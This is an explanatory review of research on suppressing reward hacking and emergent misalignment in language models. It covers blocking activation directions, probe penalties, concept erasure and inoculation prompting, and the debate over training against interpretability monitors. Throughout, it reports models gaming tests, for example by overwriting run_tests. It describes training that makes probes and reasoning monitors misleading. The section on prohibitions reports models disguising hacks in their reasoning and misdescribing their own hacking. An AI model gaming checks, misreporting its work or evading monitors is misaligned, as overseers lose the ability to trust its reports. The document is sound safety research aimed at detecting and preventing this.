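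Many lies from the model in the second row of the table scored just below the threshold used in labelling, but well above truthful answers. A stricter threshold would have caught them but caused more false alarms.

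## Whether the behaviour returns by another route

The third premise behind blocking a direction is that training finds no substitute for it. If a substitute is possible, the hack rate may be low only because training stopped before finding one. Rerouting is the return of a blocked behaviour through other directions, layers or weights. It takes several forms, each with a different observable sign.

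| Form | What happens | What would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Existing backup | Another part of the model already supports the behaviour | The behaviour persists as soon as the hook goes on, before any training |
| Substitute in the same layer | Training builds or strengthens another direction at the blocked layer | The behaviour returns during training, and stops if that layer's activations are swapped for the original model's |
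| Bypass in later layers | Layers after the block learn to produce the behaviour from what they can still read | The behaviour survives that swap, but doesn't return if the later layers are frozen during training |
| Change of meaning | Training alters what the component along d represents | Adding d to the trained model no longer has its old effect |
| Return of the old component | The hook left the old route intact | The behaviour appears only with the hook off |

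When an old component returns, the behaviour takes its original path, so this isn't strictly rerouting, but the two look the same in an evaluation run only without the hook. Several forms can also occur together. Models trained with refusal feature adversarial training kept refusing without the refusal direction, which shows that a model can learn a substitute.

### Backups that exist before training

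When researchers remove part of a trained model, the behaviour they expected to destroy often partly survives. They call this self-repair. It happens without further training, so it shows how much a model can compensate using its existing weights.

The standard example comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads help write that name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the correct name's lead over the wrong one, initially 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

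A backup can be impossible to spot in the intact model. If two parts are active and either is enough to produce a behaviour, removing one changes nothing, just as removing an irrelevant part would. Gong and colleagues therefore measure the effect of removing each head twice, once in the intact model and once with the main heads removed, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. This identified the known backups with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. Someone planning to block a hacking direction could run the same kind of search before training starts, with the hook blocking that direction.

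Some self-repair involves no backup switching on at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried over half of the effect on the verdict. Many other parts pushed against the verdict in proportion to the signal from those neurons. The contribution of such a part follows a straight line:

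E = a + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the intact model and 0 when the main neurons no longer distinguish true from false. If a = 1 and γ = −2, the part's contribution is −1 in the intact model and +1 once the signal is gone. The part appears to compensate for the lost signal, but its rule hasn't changed. Of 81 parts that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues chose the parts for their links to words such as "true" and "false", so the proportion may be lower elsewhere.

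*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found both mechanisms in Pythia-410M. As ten attention heads that retrieve earlier text were removed one at a time, backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress copying stopped doing so.

All three papers remove heads or neurons instead of a direction, and none concerns reward hacking. Their results are still a reason to measure the hack rate with the hook on before any training. That takes a large sample for a model like Qwen3-4B, which hacked 0.09% of the time at the start, so 10,000 answers without the hook would contain only about nine hacks.

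### A strong feature and a weak one

Suppose two features of the activations indicate when to produce some behaviour. One has size 1 along d, and the other has size 0.2 in a different direction. The strength of the behaviour is

y = w₁ + 0.2w₂

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights that later layers give the two features. Both start at zero, the target is y = 1, and the loss is ½(1 − y)².

Gradient descent raises each weight in proportion to its feature's size and to the remaining error, 1 − y. The growth of w₁ raises y at 1 times the error, and the growth of w₂ raises it at 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 times the error. Without a block, the behaviour therefore grows at 1.04 times the error. With d blocked, it grows at 0.04 times the error, which is 26 times slower.

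| | No block | d blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Final weight on the strong feature | 0.96 | 0 |
| Final weight on the weak feature | 0.19 | 5 |
| Steps to reach 90% of the behaviour (step size 0.1) | 21 | 575 |
| Behaviour after 21 steps | 90% | 8% |
| Behaviour in the end | 100% | 100% |

The block delays the behaviour but doesn't prevent it. The weight on the weak feature grows to 5, which gives 5 × 0.2 = 1. A researcher who stopped both runs at step 21 would see the behaviour at 90% without the block and 8% with it, and might conclude that the block worked.

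The delay is shorter with Adam, because its step sizes depend little on the size of the gradient. If Adam moves every weight by the same amount per step, y grows one-sixth as fast with the block, because each step adds 0.2 times that amount instead of 1.2 times.

In the same example, a block would prevent the behaviour if no other feature carried the information and training couldn't create one, or if training ended during the delay.

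A penalty that keeps the weights near their starting point can also make the difference between training with and without the block permanent. Adding ½ρ(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss makes y settle at s / (s + ρ), where s is 1.04 without the block and 0.04 with it. With ρ = 0.4, the behaviour settles at 72% of its full strength without the block and 9% with it. In reinforcement learning, a penalty for departing from the starting model might have a similar effect.

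How much of the unwanted behaviour returns also depends on competition from honest solutions. Suppose a third feature, of size 0.5, leads to a correct solution that satisfies the loss equally well and closes the error at a rate of 0.25. Without the block, the unwanted behaviour contributes 1.04 / 1.29, or 81%, of the total rate. With the block, it contributes 0.04 / 0.29, or 14%, and stops growing once no error remains. GRPO stops similarly once all the answers in a group earn the same reward.

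### How training builds a new feature

In this example, the weak feature already exists and only the weights that read it can change. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, worked out what happens when the layers before the block can learn as well. In their simplest model, a matrix W encodes the input x, a projection P removes the direction that carries an unwanted feature u, and a vector w reads off the prediction:

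ŷ = w·PWx

Let δ be the error on each example. Under gradient descent, the column of W that encodes u changes at the rate

−(Pw) · mean(δu)

Just after the projection is applied, the error consists of what u previously explained. If u has variance 1 and a coefficient of β in the best prediction, mean(δu) is −β, so the new encoding grows at the rate βPw. This rate doesn't depend on any leftover trace of u, so the encoding can grow without a weak feature to start from.

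The new encoding grows along Pw, the direction w already uses to read the wanted features, so the model doesn't have to learn a new way to read it. If β = 1 and Pw has length 1, the prediction regains about a tenth of its dependence on u by time 0.1, while the weak feature in the earlier example would need until time 2.6. The 26-fold delay therefore doesn't indicate how long a block would last in a real model.

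The old encoding of u stays in place while the new one forms. Once the new encoding is complete, turning off the projection lets both take effect, so in this linear model the prediction depends on u twice as strongly as it did before the projection was applied. In a deeper network, training pushes every layer before the hook to rebuild u, and only the layer directly before the hook has the part of its output matrix along d frozen.

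Finding the direction again as it moves, and removing it, can also remove wanted features. Fel and colleagues tried this in a small network with a nonlinear layer on each side of the projection. The best possible accuracy on the network's task was 0.792, or 0.608 without using the unwanted feature, u. With a fixed projection, a linear probe could recover u perfectly again by step 100, and accuracy returned to its maximum. Ablating the new direction then lowered accuracy to between 0.42 and 0.56, below the 0.608 possible without u, because that direction also carried some of the wanted features.

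When the direction was recomputed every 20 steps, the network learned an encoding that ablation couldn't remove, and within 600 to 800 steps a fresh ablation left accuracy within 0.01 of the maximum. Just before each update, a linear probe could hardly read u, but a nonlinear probe still could.

The network had encoded u roughly as a product with a wanted feature. For example, suppose c is a wanted feature that is +1 or −1 equally often, and the network writes uc. The average of uc is zero for any value of u, so a linear probe can't detect u. But a later layer that also receives c can multiply uc by c to recover u. This multiplication requires a nonlinear layer after the projection. When Fel and colleagues removed that layer, the network couldn't use the product, and accuracy fell to chance as each new projection removed more of the wanted features.

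DINOv2, an image model, showed two kinds of rerouting when trained to classify birds whose backgrounds perfectly predicted the label. When the classifier was penalised for using a fixed background direction, the model encoded the background along a different direction. When all linear information about the background was removed at layer 9, a newly fitted linear probe detected the background with an AUROC of only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. Linear probes could read the background again within two layers.

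### BLOCK-EM over more epochs

BLOCK-EM's penalty on 20 SAE latents nearly eliminated emergent misalignment during one epoch of training. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer with the penalty still in place, misalignment gradually returned, even at high strengths. One model they examined closely, trained for two epochs at λ = 3,000, gave misaligned answers about 32% of the time, compared with 40% after one epoch without a penalty.

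The penalty stayed close to zero throughout training, so Ustaomeroglu and Qu conclude that the returning misalignment didn't come from the original 20 latents. This is probably right, but the training program computes the penalty on financial advice, while the misalignment appears on unrelated prompts. The latents could be inactive on the financial advice but active on the unrelated prompts.

The researchers considered three explanations for the behaviour's return. The latents might have changed their meaning, the layers after the penalty might have learned to bypass it, or the layers up to the penalty might have learned to represent the behaviour along other directions.

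To check whether the SAE's latents had changed meaning, the researchers measured how accurately it still reconstructed activations at layer 20. It remained accurate, so its dictionary still fitted the model. They treat this only as a sanity check, and it is weak evidence that the meanings were unchanged, because an SAE can reconstruct activations well even if one of its latents now has a different effect on behaviour. Steering the retrained model along the original latents would be a more direct test.

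To test for a bypass, they froze layers 21 to 32 and trained only the layers up to the penalty. Misalignment still returned, so it didn't require changes in the later layers. Those layers may still contribute when they are trained.

They also used activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another while both process the same text. At every token the misaligned model generated, they replaced its layer-20 activation with the original model's. Misalignment fell to 0%, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals. Layers 21 to 32 kept their new weights, so the misalignment didn't come from those weights alone but also required something in the layer-20 activations. Because the patch replaces the whole vector, it doesn't show which directions mattered.

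Another patching experiment replaced only the prompt's activations, one layer at a time. Patching layers before the penalty reduced misalignment more than patching layer 20 or later ones. Ustaomeroglu and Qu regard this as weak evidence that the earlier layers were responsible, but it may be even weaker than that. Attention at every layer carries information from the prompt to the generated tokens. A patch at an early layer changes that information at all the layers after it, whereas a patch at layer 20 changes it only from that point on. Early patches might therefore have a larger effect regardless of where the misalignment arose.

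Next, they repeated the search that had produced the first set of latents, this time comparing the misaligned model with the original model. The best 20 latents averaged 14 percentage points on the combined score for inducing and repairing misalignment, compared with 24 for the first set. So layer 20 still contained directions that could control misalignment, though less strongly.

Finally, they trained again while penalising latents from both searches, and misalignment stayed lower at every epoch and penalty strength they compared. This fits the idea that the model had switched to directions outside the original set, but the combined set also had 100 latents instead of 20. In their other experiments, larger sets generally reduced misalignment more, and which model the latents came from made little difference. Training with 100 latents from the first search alone would show whether the new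 ones mattered.

The combined evidence favours a substitute at or before layer 20, as Fel and colleagues' linear model predicts for a fixed block. Much of the misalignment came back by the second epoch even though it was only a side effect of the training task.

### When a direction and the behaviour disagree

Checking a blocked direction after training can mislead because its relation to the behaviour may have changed. Fel and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with a loss that passed gradients through a probe for harmful text. The model gave fewer harmful answers, but after 400 updates the original probe had an AUROC of 0.30, meaning it now tended to score harmful text lower than safe text. New linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87, so the information remained in a different linear form.

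A direction can also move a long way without making the old probe useless, so a changed angle alone doesn't show that a monitor has failed. When Fel and colleagues instead computed the reward with a frozen copy of the model, the harmfulness direction in the trained model rotated by about 50 degrees, but the original probe's AUROC was still 0.84.

A student project at Stanford University found a small disagreement of another kind. The student trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by GRPO on two-option questions in which the user always suggested the wrong answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, minus a penalty of up to 1 if another language model judged the response deferential. The student then measured the component of the model's activations along a sycophancy direction at layer 20. Before GRPO training, adding this direction to the model had raised judged sycophancy from 4 to 90 out of 100,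 so the direction could cause sycophancy.

| Training | Change in judged deference (0–100 scale) | Change in the component |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correctness only | −3.0 | −0.06 |
| With judge penalty, first run | −4.4 | +0.29 |
| With judge penalty, second run | −7.5 | +0.22 |
| With judge penalty and direction penalty | −1.7 | −2.76 |

With the judge penalty, answers looked less deferential while the sycophancy component rose. In the student's audit, the component rose by 0.32 when the untrained model read the first run's answers, almost the same as the 0.29 rise with the trained model. Training had changed what the model wrote, but there was no sign that it had changed how the model represented a given text. These results point to a simpler explanation than the model learning to hide its sycophancy from the judge. The judge and the direction gave conflicting results for the same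 answers, and either could have been wrong.

The rise is also small, at about a tenth of the component's normal standard deviation between prompts (2.22). It was statistically significant in both runs, but both used the same model, task and method of estimating the direction.

Adding a direction penalty to the reward lowered the component sharply, but the judge's deference scores didn't fall significantly. Measured with the untrained model, the text accounted for only 2.01 points of the 2.76-point drop. The remaining 27% came from changes in the trained model's activations. The direction penalty had no upper limit, and a change of one standard deviation in the component counted as much as the judge's whole scale, so training mainly lowered the component. This is a plausible example of training lowering a probe's reading without changing the behaviour, but the student ran this version once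 and didn't try other weightings, so it is a weak basis for a general conclusion.

### A reward hack that did not return

Fel and colleagues also tested a direction penalty on reward hacking, and it worked better than their theory might suggest. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to combine numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave a range that included the target and told the model not to open a file containing the exact target. Under ordinary GRPO, the share of answers that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. A penalty along a random direction made no difference.

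With a score along a hacking direction subtracted from the reward, the model almost stopped opening the file within about ten updates. By the end of training, it solved 96% to 98% of the problems honestly. In one version, gradients also flowed through the score, and the original probe's balanced accuracy fell from 98% to 57% by update 150. The hack still stayed suppressed, and a newly fitted probe identified it with 97% to 98% accuracy.

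The models trained with the penalty learned to avoid more than one particular file. On chess puzzles, which they had never trained on, they opened a forbidden file of solutions in at most 0.4% of episodes, compared with 30% for the untrained model.

However, rerouting was unusually unnecessary in this environment because the target was always the lowest number in the range, so the model could learn an honest way to earn the full reward on every problem. In the example with three features, this kind of competition favours a block. LeetCode problems that the model can seldom solve would be a harder test. A longer run would be too, since Fel and colleagues' small network took several hundred steps to find its nonlinear route.

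## What removal costs, and how simpler methods compare

A block that permanently suppresses hacking is of little use if the finished model can no longer do its task. In Fel and colleagues' number task, the penalised model still solved nearly every problem, but performance visibly fell in several other experiments. Removal can hurt performance because the task needs the same direction, because the estimated direction contains features of the task, or because a monitor built on it discards or penalises honest answers. Developers also have to weigh these losses against the drawbacks of methods that leave activations alone, such as adding training data, checking outputs and closing the loophole.

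### The smallest edit that erases a concept

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proved that linear classifiers can't tell two groups of activations apart if and only if the groups have the same average. Ablating the difference of means between hacks and other answers is therefore enough to stop any linear classifier from telling them apart, whereas ablating a probe's weights usually isn't.

Many edits satisfy the condition, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least on average. For two groups, its formula reduces to

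h′ = h − δ · (w·(h − μ)) / (w·δ)

Here δ is the difference between the two groups' means, μ is the overall mean, and w is Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. If the noise is Gaussian and the same in both groups, w points in the same direction as the weights of the best linear classifier. LEACE therefore measures the concept along w, as a probe would, but subtracts it along δ.

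In the earlier example, hacking raises the first of two coordinates by 1, and their noise has correlation 0.9. If half of the answers are hacks and the activations average zero, ablating the first coordinate changes the activations by a mean squared distance of 1.25. LEACE instead replaces the first coordinate with 0.9 times the second, which reduces that distance to 0.44. Already-trained later layers should work better after the smaller change. But both edits leave only the information in the second coordinate, so a model that keeps training with either edit in place could adapt to it.

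The theorem needs labelled examples of the concept and covers only linear classifiers. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that erasing a concept so that no nonlinear classifier can detect it, without doing damage, is generally intractable. They also leave open whether a network would learn during training to get around the erasure by encoding the concept nonlinearly. Fel and colleagues' small network later did this.

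Even the smallest possible edit can reduce accuracy. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, a classifier's accuracy at predicting professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between men and women in how often it recognised their professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But after they retrained the classifier, a single linear layer, on the erased representations, the gap rose to 0.158, which undid about two thirds of the improvement.

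Erasing information about parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) at every layer of a language model did far more damage than erasing a random subspace of the same size, which hardly changed either model tested. LLaMA 7B's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, and Pythia 12B's rose from 0.62 to 3.20. Pythia's loss was then worse than the 2.66 that results from predicting each token from its frequency alone. An older method that erases the same information with a larger edit raised LLaMA 7B's loss to 3.24, so part of the damage can come from the method used to remove a concept.

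For a coding model, a hacking direction could resemble either case, depending on how much honest coding also relies on it.

Erasing many directions at once increases the risk of losing useful information. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) constructs a case in which exact LEACE turns every representation into zero. In this case, the concept has as many dimensions as the representation, and each useful factor varies slightly with the concept. Even a small covariance is enough, because LEACE has to remove all covariance between the representation and the concept.

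### When the estimated direction contains the task

The direction may contain information about the task even when the model represents the task and the concept separately. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* for a max-margin classifier, which puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Logistic regression approaches the same solution if trained long enough on perfectly separable data.

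Suppose each activation has a task coordinate and a concept coordinate. Typical examples lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with a few exceptions at (1, −2) and (−1, 2). The concept coordinate alone classifies the concept correctly in every example, and the nearest examples are at distance 1 from the boundary. The direction (0.45, 0.89) is also always correct, but its nearest examples are at distance 1.34, so a classifier that maximizes this distance uses that direction instead. Ablating it moves (1, 1) to (0.4, −0.2). The task coordinate falls from 1 to 0.4, so typical examples lose most of their task signal.

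The proof assumes that the representation is fixed, that the task and the concept have separate coordinates, and that the concept coordinates alone are enough to predict the concept. It also requires the task features to predict the concept on the examples nearest the clean boundary.

A difference of means can have the same problem. If 80% of the examples are typical, it also points along (0.45, 0.89). If half are typical, it points along (0, 1), and removing it leaves the task intact. Researchers can therefore fix the problem by balancing their examples. Balancing doesn't help the max-margin classifier, which depends only on the examples nearest its boundary, however rare they are.

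In the overwrite-tests loophole, a hack is by definition code that fails the real tests. Comparing hacks with correct solutions therefore also compares wrong code with right code, and probably hard problems with easy ones. Wu and Tang's sentence pairs avoid this particular confusion because they are about topics other than programming.

Kumar and colleagues also tested a method that repeatedly trains a probe and ablates its direction. They applied it to classifiers built not to use the concept, so a good method would not have changed them. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept was the presence of negation words. Its accuracy fell to chance whenever the task and concept labels were correlated. On two Twitter datasets, classifier accuracy fell below 60%. Stopping early wasn't safe either, because on synthetic text the classifier had started to rely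 on the concept the method was meant to remove by the time accuracy began to drop.

Much of this collapse comes from the repetition. In Belrose and colleagues' comparison on parts of speech, 20 rounds of the repeated method removed 360 dimensions, while LEACE removed 17. Ablating a single direction corresponds to the first round, which does much less damage. LEACE still removes task information if the concept and task are correlated in the labelled examples, because the difference of means then has a task component that complete linear erasure has to remove. According to *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025), earlier methods that kept more task information did so by giving up the guarantee of erasure.

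### Five defences against emergent misalignment

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared preventative steering with four methods that need no direction. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice, using these defences:

- A KL penalty, which raises the loss when the model's predictions depart from those of the original model.
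- A penalty on the distance between the two models' activations, in any direction.
- Preventative steering with an "evil" persona vector.
- Inoculation prompting, here the instruction "You are an evil, malicious assistant."
- Safety data, meaning ordinary good answers mixed into the training data, equal to 5% of its size.

They chose some of the safety data by how much worse misaligned models predict it than the aligned model does. If the losses are L′ and L, an answer's score is

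s = (L′ − L) / (L + ε)

where ε is a small constant that keeps very low values of L from dominating. They also dropped refusals, which ranked high but made the finished model less coherent. The figures below are averages over the four datasets.

| Defence | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | Incoherent answers to unrelated questions | Bad answers in the training domain |
|---|---|---|---|
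| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Activation distance penalty | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Random safety data | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Selected safety data | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

Kaczér and colleagues rate the selected data best overall. They want a defence that blocks only the broader misbehaviour, so they count it as a success when the model still learns the narrow task, even if that task is giving bad advice. A developer who wants to prevent reward hacking wants the opposite result in the last column, because the hack is what the training teaches. The selected data did not reduce the trained behaviour, while steering and the KL penalty each removed between a third and a half of it.

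The ranking of the defences also changes with model size. In Qwen2.5-32B, misalignment averaged 30.3% without a defence, 4.5% with either selected data or inoculation prompting, and 0.6% with steering. Each score comes from one run, and Kaczér and colleagues tuned the settings on the smaller model.

To measure the effect on harmless learning, researchers trained the 7B model to simplify algebra in which the operators had swapped meanings. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model solved 30% to 38% of these problems. With the KL penalty it solved at most 1%, although it did well when the operators kept their usual meanings. A KL penalty most strongly discourages answers to which the original model assigns very low probability, whether they are harmful or just unusual. The penalty didn't hurt learning to answer questions in Faroese, where the exact-match rate was 44.6%, compared with 41.6% under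 ordinary fine-tuning. Steering didn't hurt learning on either task.

Reinforcement learning gave a different result. Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on school maths problems, with three seeds per method.

| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 66.3% |
| GRPO | 90.7% |
| GRPO with steering, strength 1 | 66.0% |
| GRPO with steering, strength 5 | 38.3% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty, strength 0.1 | 87.7% |
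| GRPO with inoculation prompting | 91.0% |
| GRPO with 5% random safety data | 91.3% |

With the evil vector added, the model stopped producing correct answers during training, so GRPO had none to reinforce. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because its examples are fixed. The experiment didn't include a random vector for comparison, so the failure may come from steering a small model too strongly in any direction. The training task also had no loophole to exploit, so the experiment measures only the harm steering does to training, not whether steering would prevent a hack.

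### Penalties and screening on the overwrite-tests loophole

*Steering RL Training* compared two ways of using a monitor when the loophole is open. A penalty takes 3 points from any answer the monitor flags, as much as the answer would earn for passing the tests, while screening leaves flagged answers out of training. Wong tried both methods with four monitors: true labels, true labels with random errors, a linear probe, and Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge. Each setting had three runs.

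With perfect labels, the penalty kept hacking at about 0%, and screening allowed 0.9%. Both models solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole, so suppressing the hack doesn't have to reduce skill. Screening allowed some hacking because correct answers that also overwrote the tests still earned their reward, so overwriting became more common.

Using the probe as a penalty resulted in 0% hacking, even though only 80% of its classifications during training were correct. Labels that were 90% accurate resulted in 15% hacking. Wong suggests that the probe may respond to precursors of hacking, in which case some of its "errors" would be useful.

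The difference may also be due to chance. Most runs ended with either no hacking or 40% to 60% hacking, and the 15% is an average over three runs, only one of which ended with hacking. Even if a third of runs with the probe also ended with hacking, a set of three would show none about 30% of the time. The penalty should have worked less well with 70% accurate labels than with 90% accurate ones, yet none of the penalty runs with 70% accurate labels ended above 20% hacking.

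The payoffs explain why a 90% accurate monitor can fail. A successful hack earns 3.5 points, or 0.5 after the penalty, so on average it earns

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

With the 3-point penalty, hacking still earns more on average than a wrong answer that compiles, which earns 0.5. An honest attempt that succeeds with probability s earns an average of 0.5 + 3s, minus 0.3 because the monitor wrongly flags a tenth of honest answers. Honest attempts therefore earn more than hacking only on problems that the model can solve more than 20% of the time. Raising the penalty to 4 points lowers the hack's average reward to −0.1.

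Raising the penalty makes those false alarms more harmful. A probe set to flag 5% of honest answers would flag about 13 in a batch of 256, while an untrained Qwen3-4B attempts a hack only once every four or five batches. If an honest but failed answer is flagged, its reward drops from 0.5 to −2.5. When the other fifteen answers in the group also fail, its advantage is about −3.9, equal in magnitude to that of a lone successful hack. Training then discourages every token in the answer, including the sound ones.

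Task performance rose with the monitor's accuracy, with a correlation of 0.83 under screening and 0.75 under penalties. At equal accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems. But hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs and only one penalty run. One of these runs used the judge, which was less accurate on long answers. The model's answers grew longer than 1,000 tokens, the judge flagged nearly all of them, and the few hacks it missed dominated the updates.

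### What ten seeds changed

The successor study, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, used ten seeds and twice as many training steps. Its main probe was trained on general examples of deception and related behaviour, and caught only 51% of the coding hacks before training. Most runs that used this probe as a penalty still ended in hacking, and the models solved slightly fewer problems than before training. Labels with random errors worked as well as the probe or better, even when their accuracy was similar or lower. As in Ward and colleagues' toy tasks, systematic errors did more harm than random ones.

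Wong, Engels and Nanda then trained a probe on hacks from three earlier runs in the same environment. It prevented hacking when they repeated those runs and suppressed it in seven runs with new seeds. The successful probe in the first benchmark had also been trained on answers from models that already hacked. Probes therefore worked best when the developer already had examples of the hack and so could have closed the loophole.

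With a strong penalty, which grew with the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for a correct answer, 40% of runs degenerated into giving only wrong answers.

Training on easier problems reduced hacking without a monitor. All ten unmonitored runs hacked on the standard, hard set, compared with six of ten on an equally large set of easier problems. Across monitored and unmonitored runs, hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easier set. Continuing the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps changed little. The reduction fits the reward calculation above, because there are fewer easy problems on which a hack earns more reward than an honest attempt. But a 60% hacking rate is still far too high for easier problems to be a sufficient defence.

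### Asking for the hack during training

Inoculation prompting is meant to change what the model learns from a hack rather than prevent the hack. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains that the prompt's instruction ties the behaviour to an unusual context, so the model shows less of it once the instruction is removed.

In *Countdown-Code*, the prompt was a single sentence about the test passing perfectly, and hacking almost vanished once it was removed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B had used the loophole in nearly all their answers during training. *Steering RL Training* found much less consistent protection. Some runs hacked little without the prompt, while others hacked almost as much as they had with it. The most protective prompt described the loophole explicitly and also reduced coding performance most. Part of this loss may be inherent in the method, because a model that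 hacks throughout training gets little practice at solving problems.

A prompt that explains the loophole is also of limited use, because anyone who can write it could fix the environment instead. More general prompts don't have this problem. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the technique in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. It also cites evidence that part of the effect comes from training with any fixed prompt, whatever its content. Experiments therefore need an irrelevant prompt as a control, just as steering experiments need a placebo direction. After training, a prompt with a similar form can also trigger misbehaviour, even if it means the opposite.

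Forbidding the hack is simpler still. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that prohibitions delayed and reduced hacking in four models but didn't prevent it. The models often disguised the hack in their written reasoning. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B could still identify the tricks as reward hacks, yet it described its own use of them as preventing reward hacking.

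### When a direction adds something

If the developer knows the loophole, closing it is the best option and requires no monitor. If that is impractical, the next choice is usually to check the output. A short program could reject every answer that defines its own run_tests(), but it would also reject some correct solutions that define the function unnecessarily.

A small experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B suggests that a probe may add little to a simple check of the model's answers. The model had to evaluate sums, but the grader also accepted the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. The model found this loophole only after the prompt showed the wrong result as a hint, and it then learned to copy the hint within about five training steps. A linear probe separated copied answers from honest ones with an AUC of 0.998, but comparing the answer with the hint was right every time. Before the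 model began to write, the probe's AUC was 0.565, close to chance, so it gave no early warning. When the grader also required written steps, the model got better at arithmetic, and no disguised version of the hack appeared. The experiment used one tiny model, with one run per setting.

On tasks like these, an output check is bound to do well because researchers use the output to decide what counts as a hack. A direction could be more useful where nobody can compute the right answer, as with flattery or invented facts. Even there, a language model that reads the text may do better than a direction. In Wong, Engels and Nanda's biography task, the best judge cut hallucination by 86.2 percentage points, compared with 9 for the best probe. On medical sycophancy, the two were nearly equal. But the judges were much larger than Qwen3-4B, and a developer training the most capable model available has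 no stronger model to use as a judge.

That leaves two main uses for a direction. It can give evidence about what the model represents when the text alone is ambiguous, such as whether a false statement is a lie or a mistake. It might also detect unanticipated hacks, if researchers can extract it without seeing examples of them. The general deception probe was a direct test of this second use and mostly failed. Wu and Tang's shortcut direction, which they also extracted without examples of the hack, did better as a penalty, but they didn't compare it with a placebo direction.

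## The dispute over using a model's internals in training

A direction that helps tell a lie from a mistake is useful for checking a finished model, but only if training hasn't made its readings misleading. Some researchers therefore think developers should reserve these readings for checking and never train on them. Others think the risk depends on how training uses the readings.

### The internals as a test

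The best-known statement of the objection is Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). Mowshowitz says developers should train a model only on its output, not on what an interpretability technique shows about how the model produced it, because they rely on the technique to detect misbehaviour. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued in 2022 that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly thoughts that are harder to detect. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) confirmed that training against a monitor can weaken the monitor.

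The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers, all else equal, avoid training a model's reasoning to "look nice". This is the nearest thing to an industry rule, but it covers written reasoning, not activations.

Training on a model's internals could make a developer more likely to release a misbehaving model, even if it makes such models rarer. Suppose ordinary training produces a well-behaved model 70% of the time, a misbehaving model that the check catches 25% of the time, and a misbehaving model that the check misses 5% of the time. If the developer discards every model that fails the check and retrains, the released model will misbehave with probability 0.05 / 0.75, or about 6.7%. Now suppose training on the internals raises the share of well-behaved models to 90%, but the check misses all the misbehaving ones. The released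 model will then misbehave 10% of the time. If training on the internals instead cut the misbehaving share to 4%, it would be the better choice, because the released model would misbehave at most 4% of the time.

Discarding models also selects for misbehaviour that the check misses, which is why its share rose from 5% to 6.7%. Mowshowitz counts any use of a monitor's findings that affects a model as such pressure. OpenAI noted that even fixing loopholes found by a monitor might have a slight effect, though it had seen no evidence of one. Developers can hardly avoid all such pressure, so Mowshowitz advises them to use it sparingly.

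### The case for training on internals

Defenders of using internals in training argue that a reward based only on outputs can't distinguish a model that answers well because it has the right aims from one that answers well because it recognises a test. A reward that also uses the model's internals might. Defenders also point out that all alignment training optimises some imperfect proxy, and they think experiments should determine whether activations are a worse proxy than outputs.

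Leaving the internals out of training doesn't guarantee that they stay readable. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) found that a model's written reasoning can become less informative even when the monitor used in training sees only the final output. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026) reviews a similar result for activations from Taufeeque and colleagues. After reinforcement learning on a coding task with no probe in the reward, general deception probes detected hard-coded answers at roughly chance level. Adding a probe penalty to the reward didn't make the representations drift further. The trained models had also become more likely to call hard-coding acceptable, so the probes' poor performance may reflect a real change in what the models treated as deceptive.

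Another argument is that reinforcement learning can still mostly reinforce honest answers when a probe misses some hacks. Suppose 16 of 32 answers are hacks, and the probe flags 15 of them and no honest answers. If every unflagged answer earns the reward, 16 of the 17 rewarded answers are honest. But this depends on enough honest answers earning the reward. On a hard problem where only two of the 16 honest attempts succeed, the missed hack is one of three rewarded answers.

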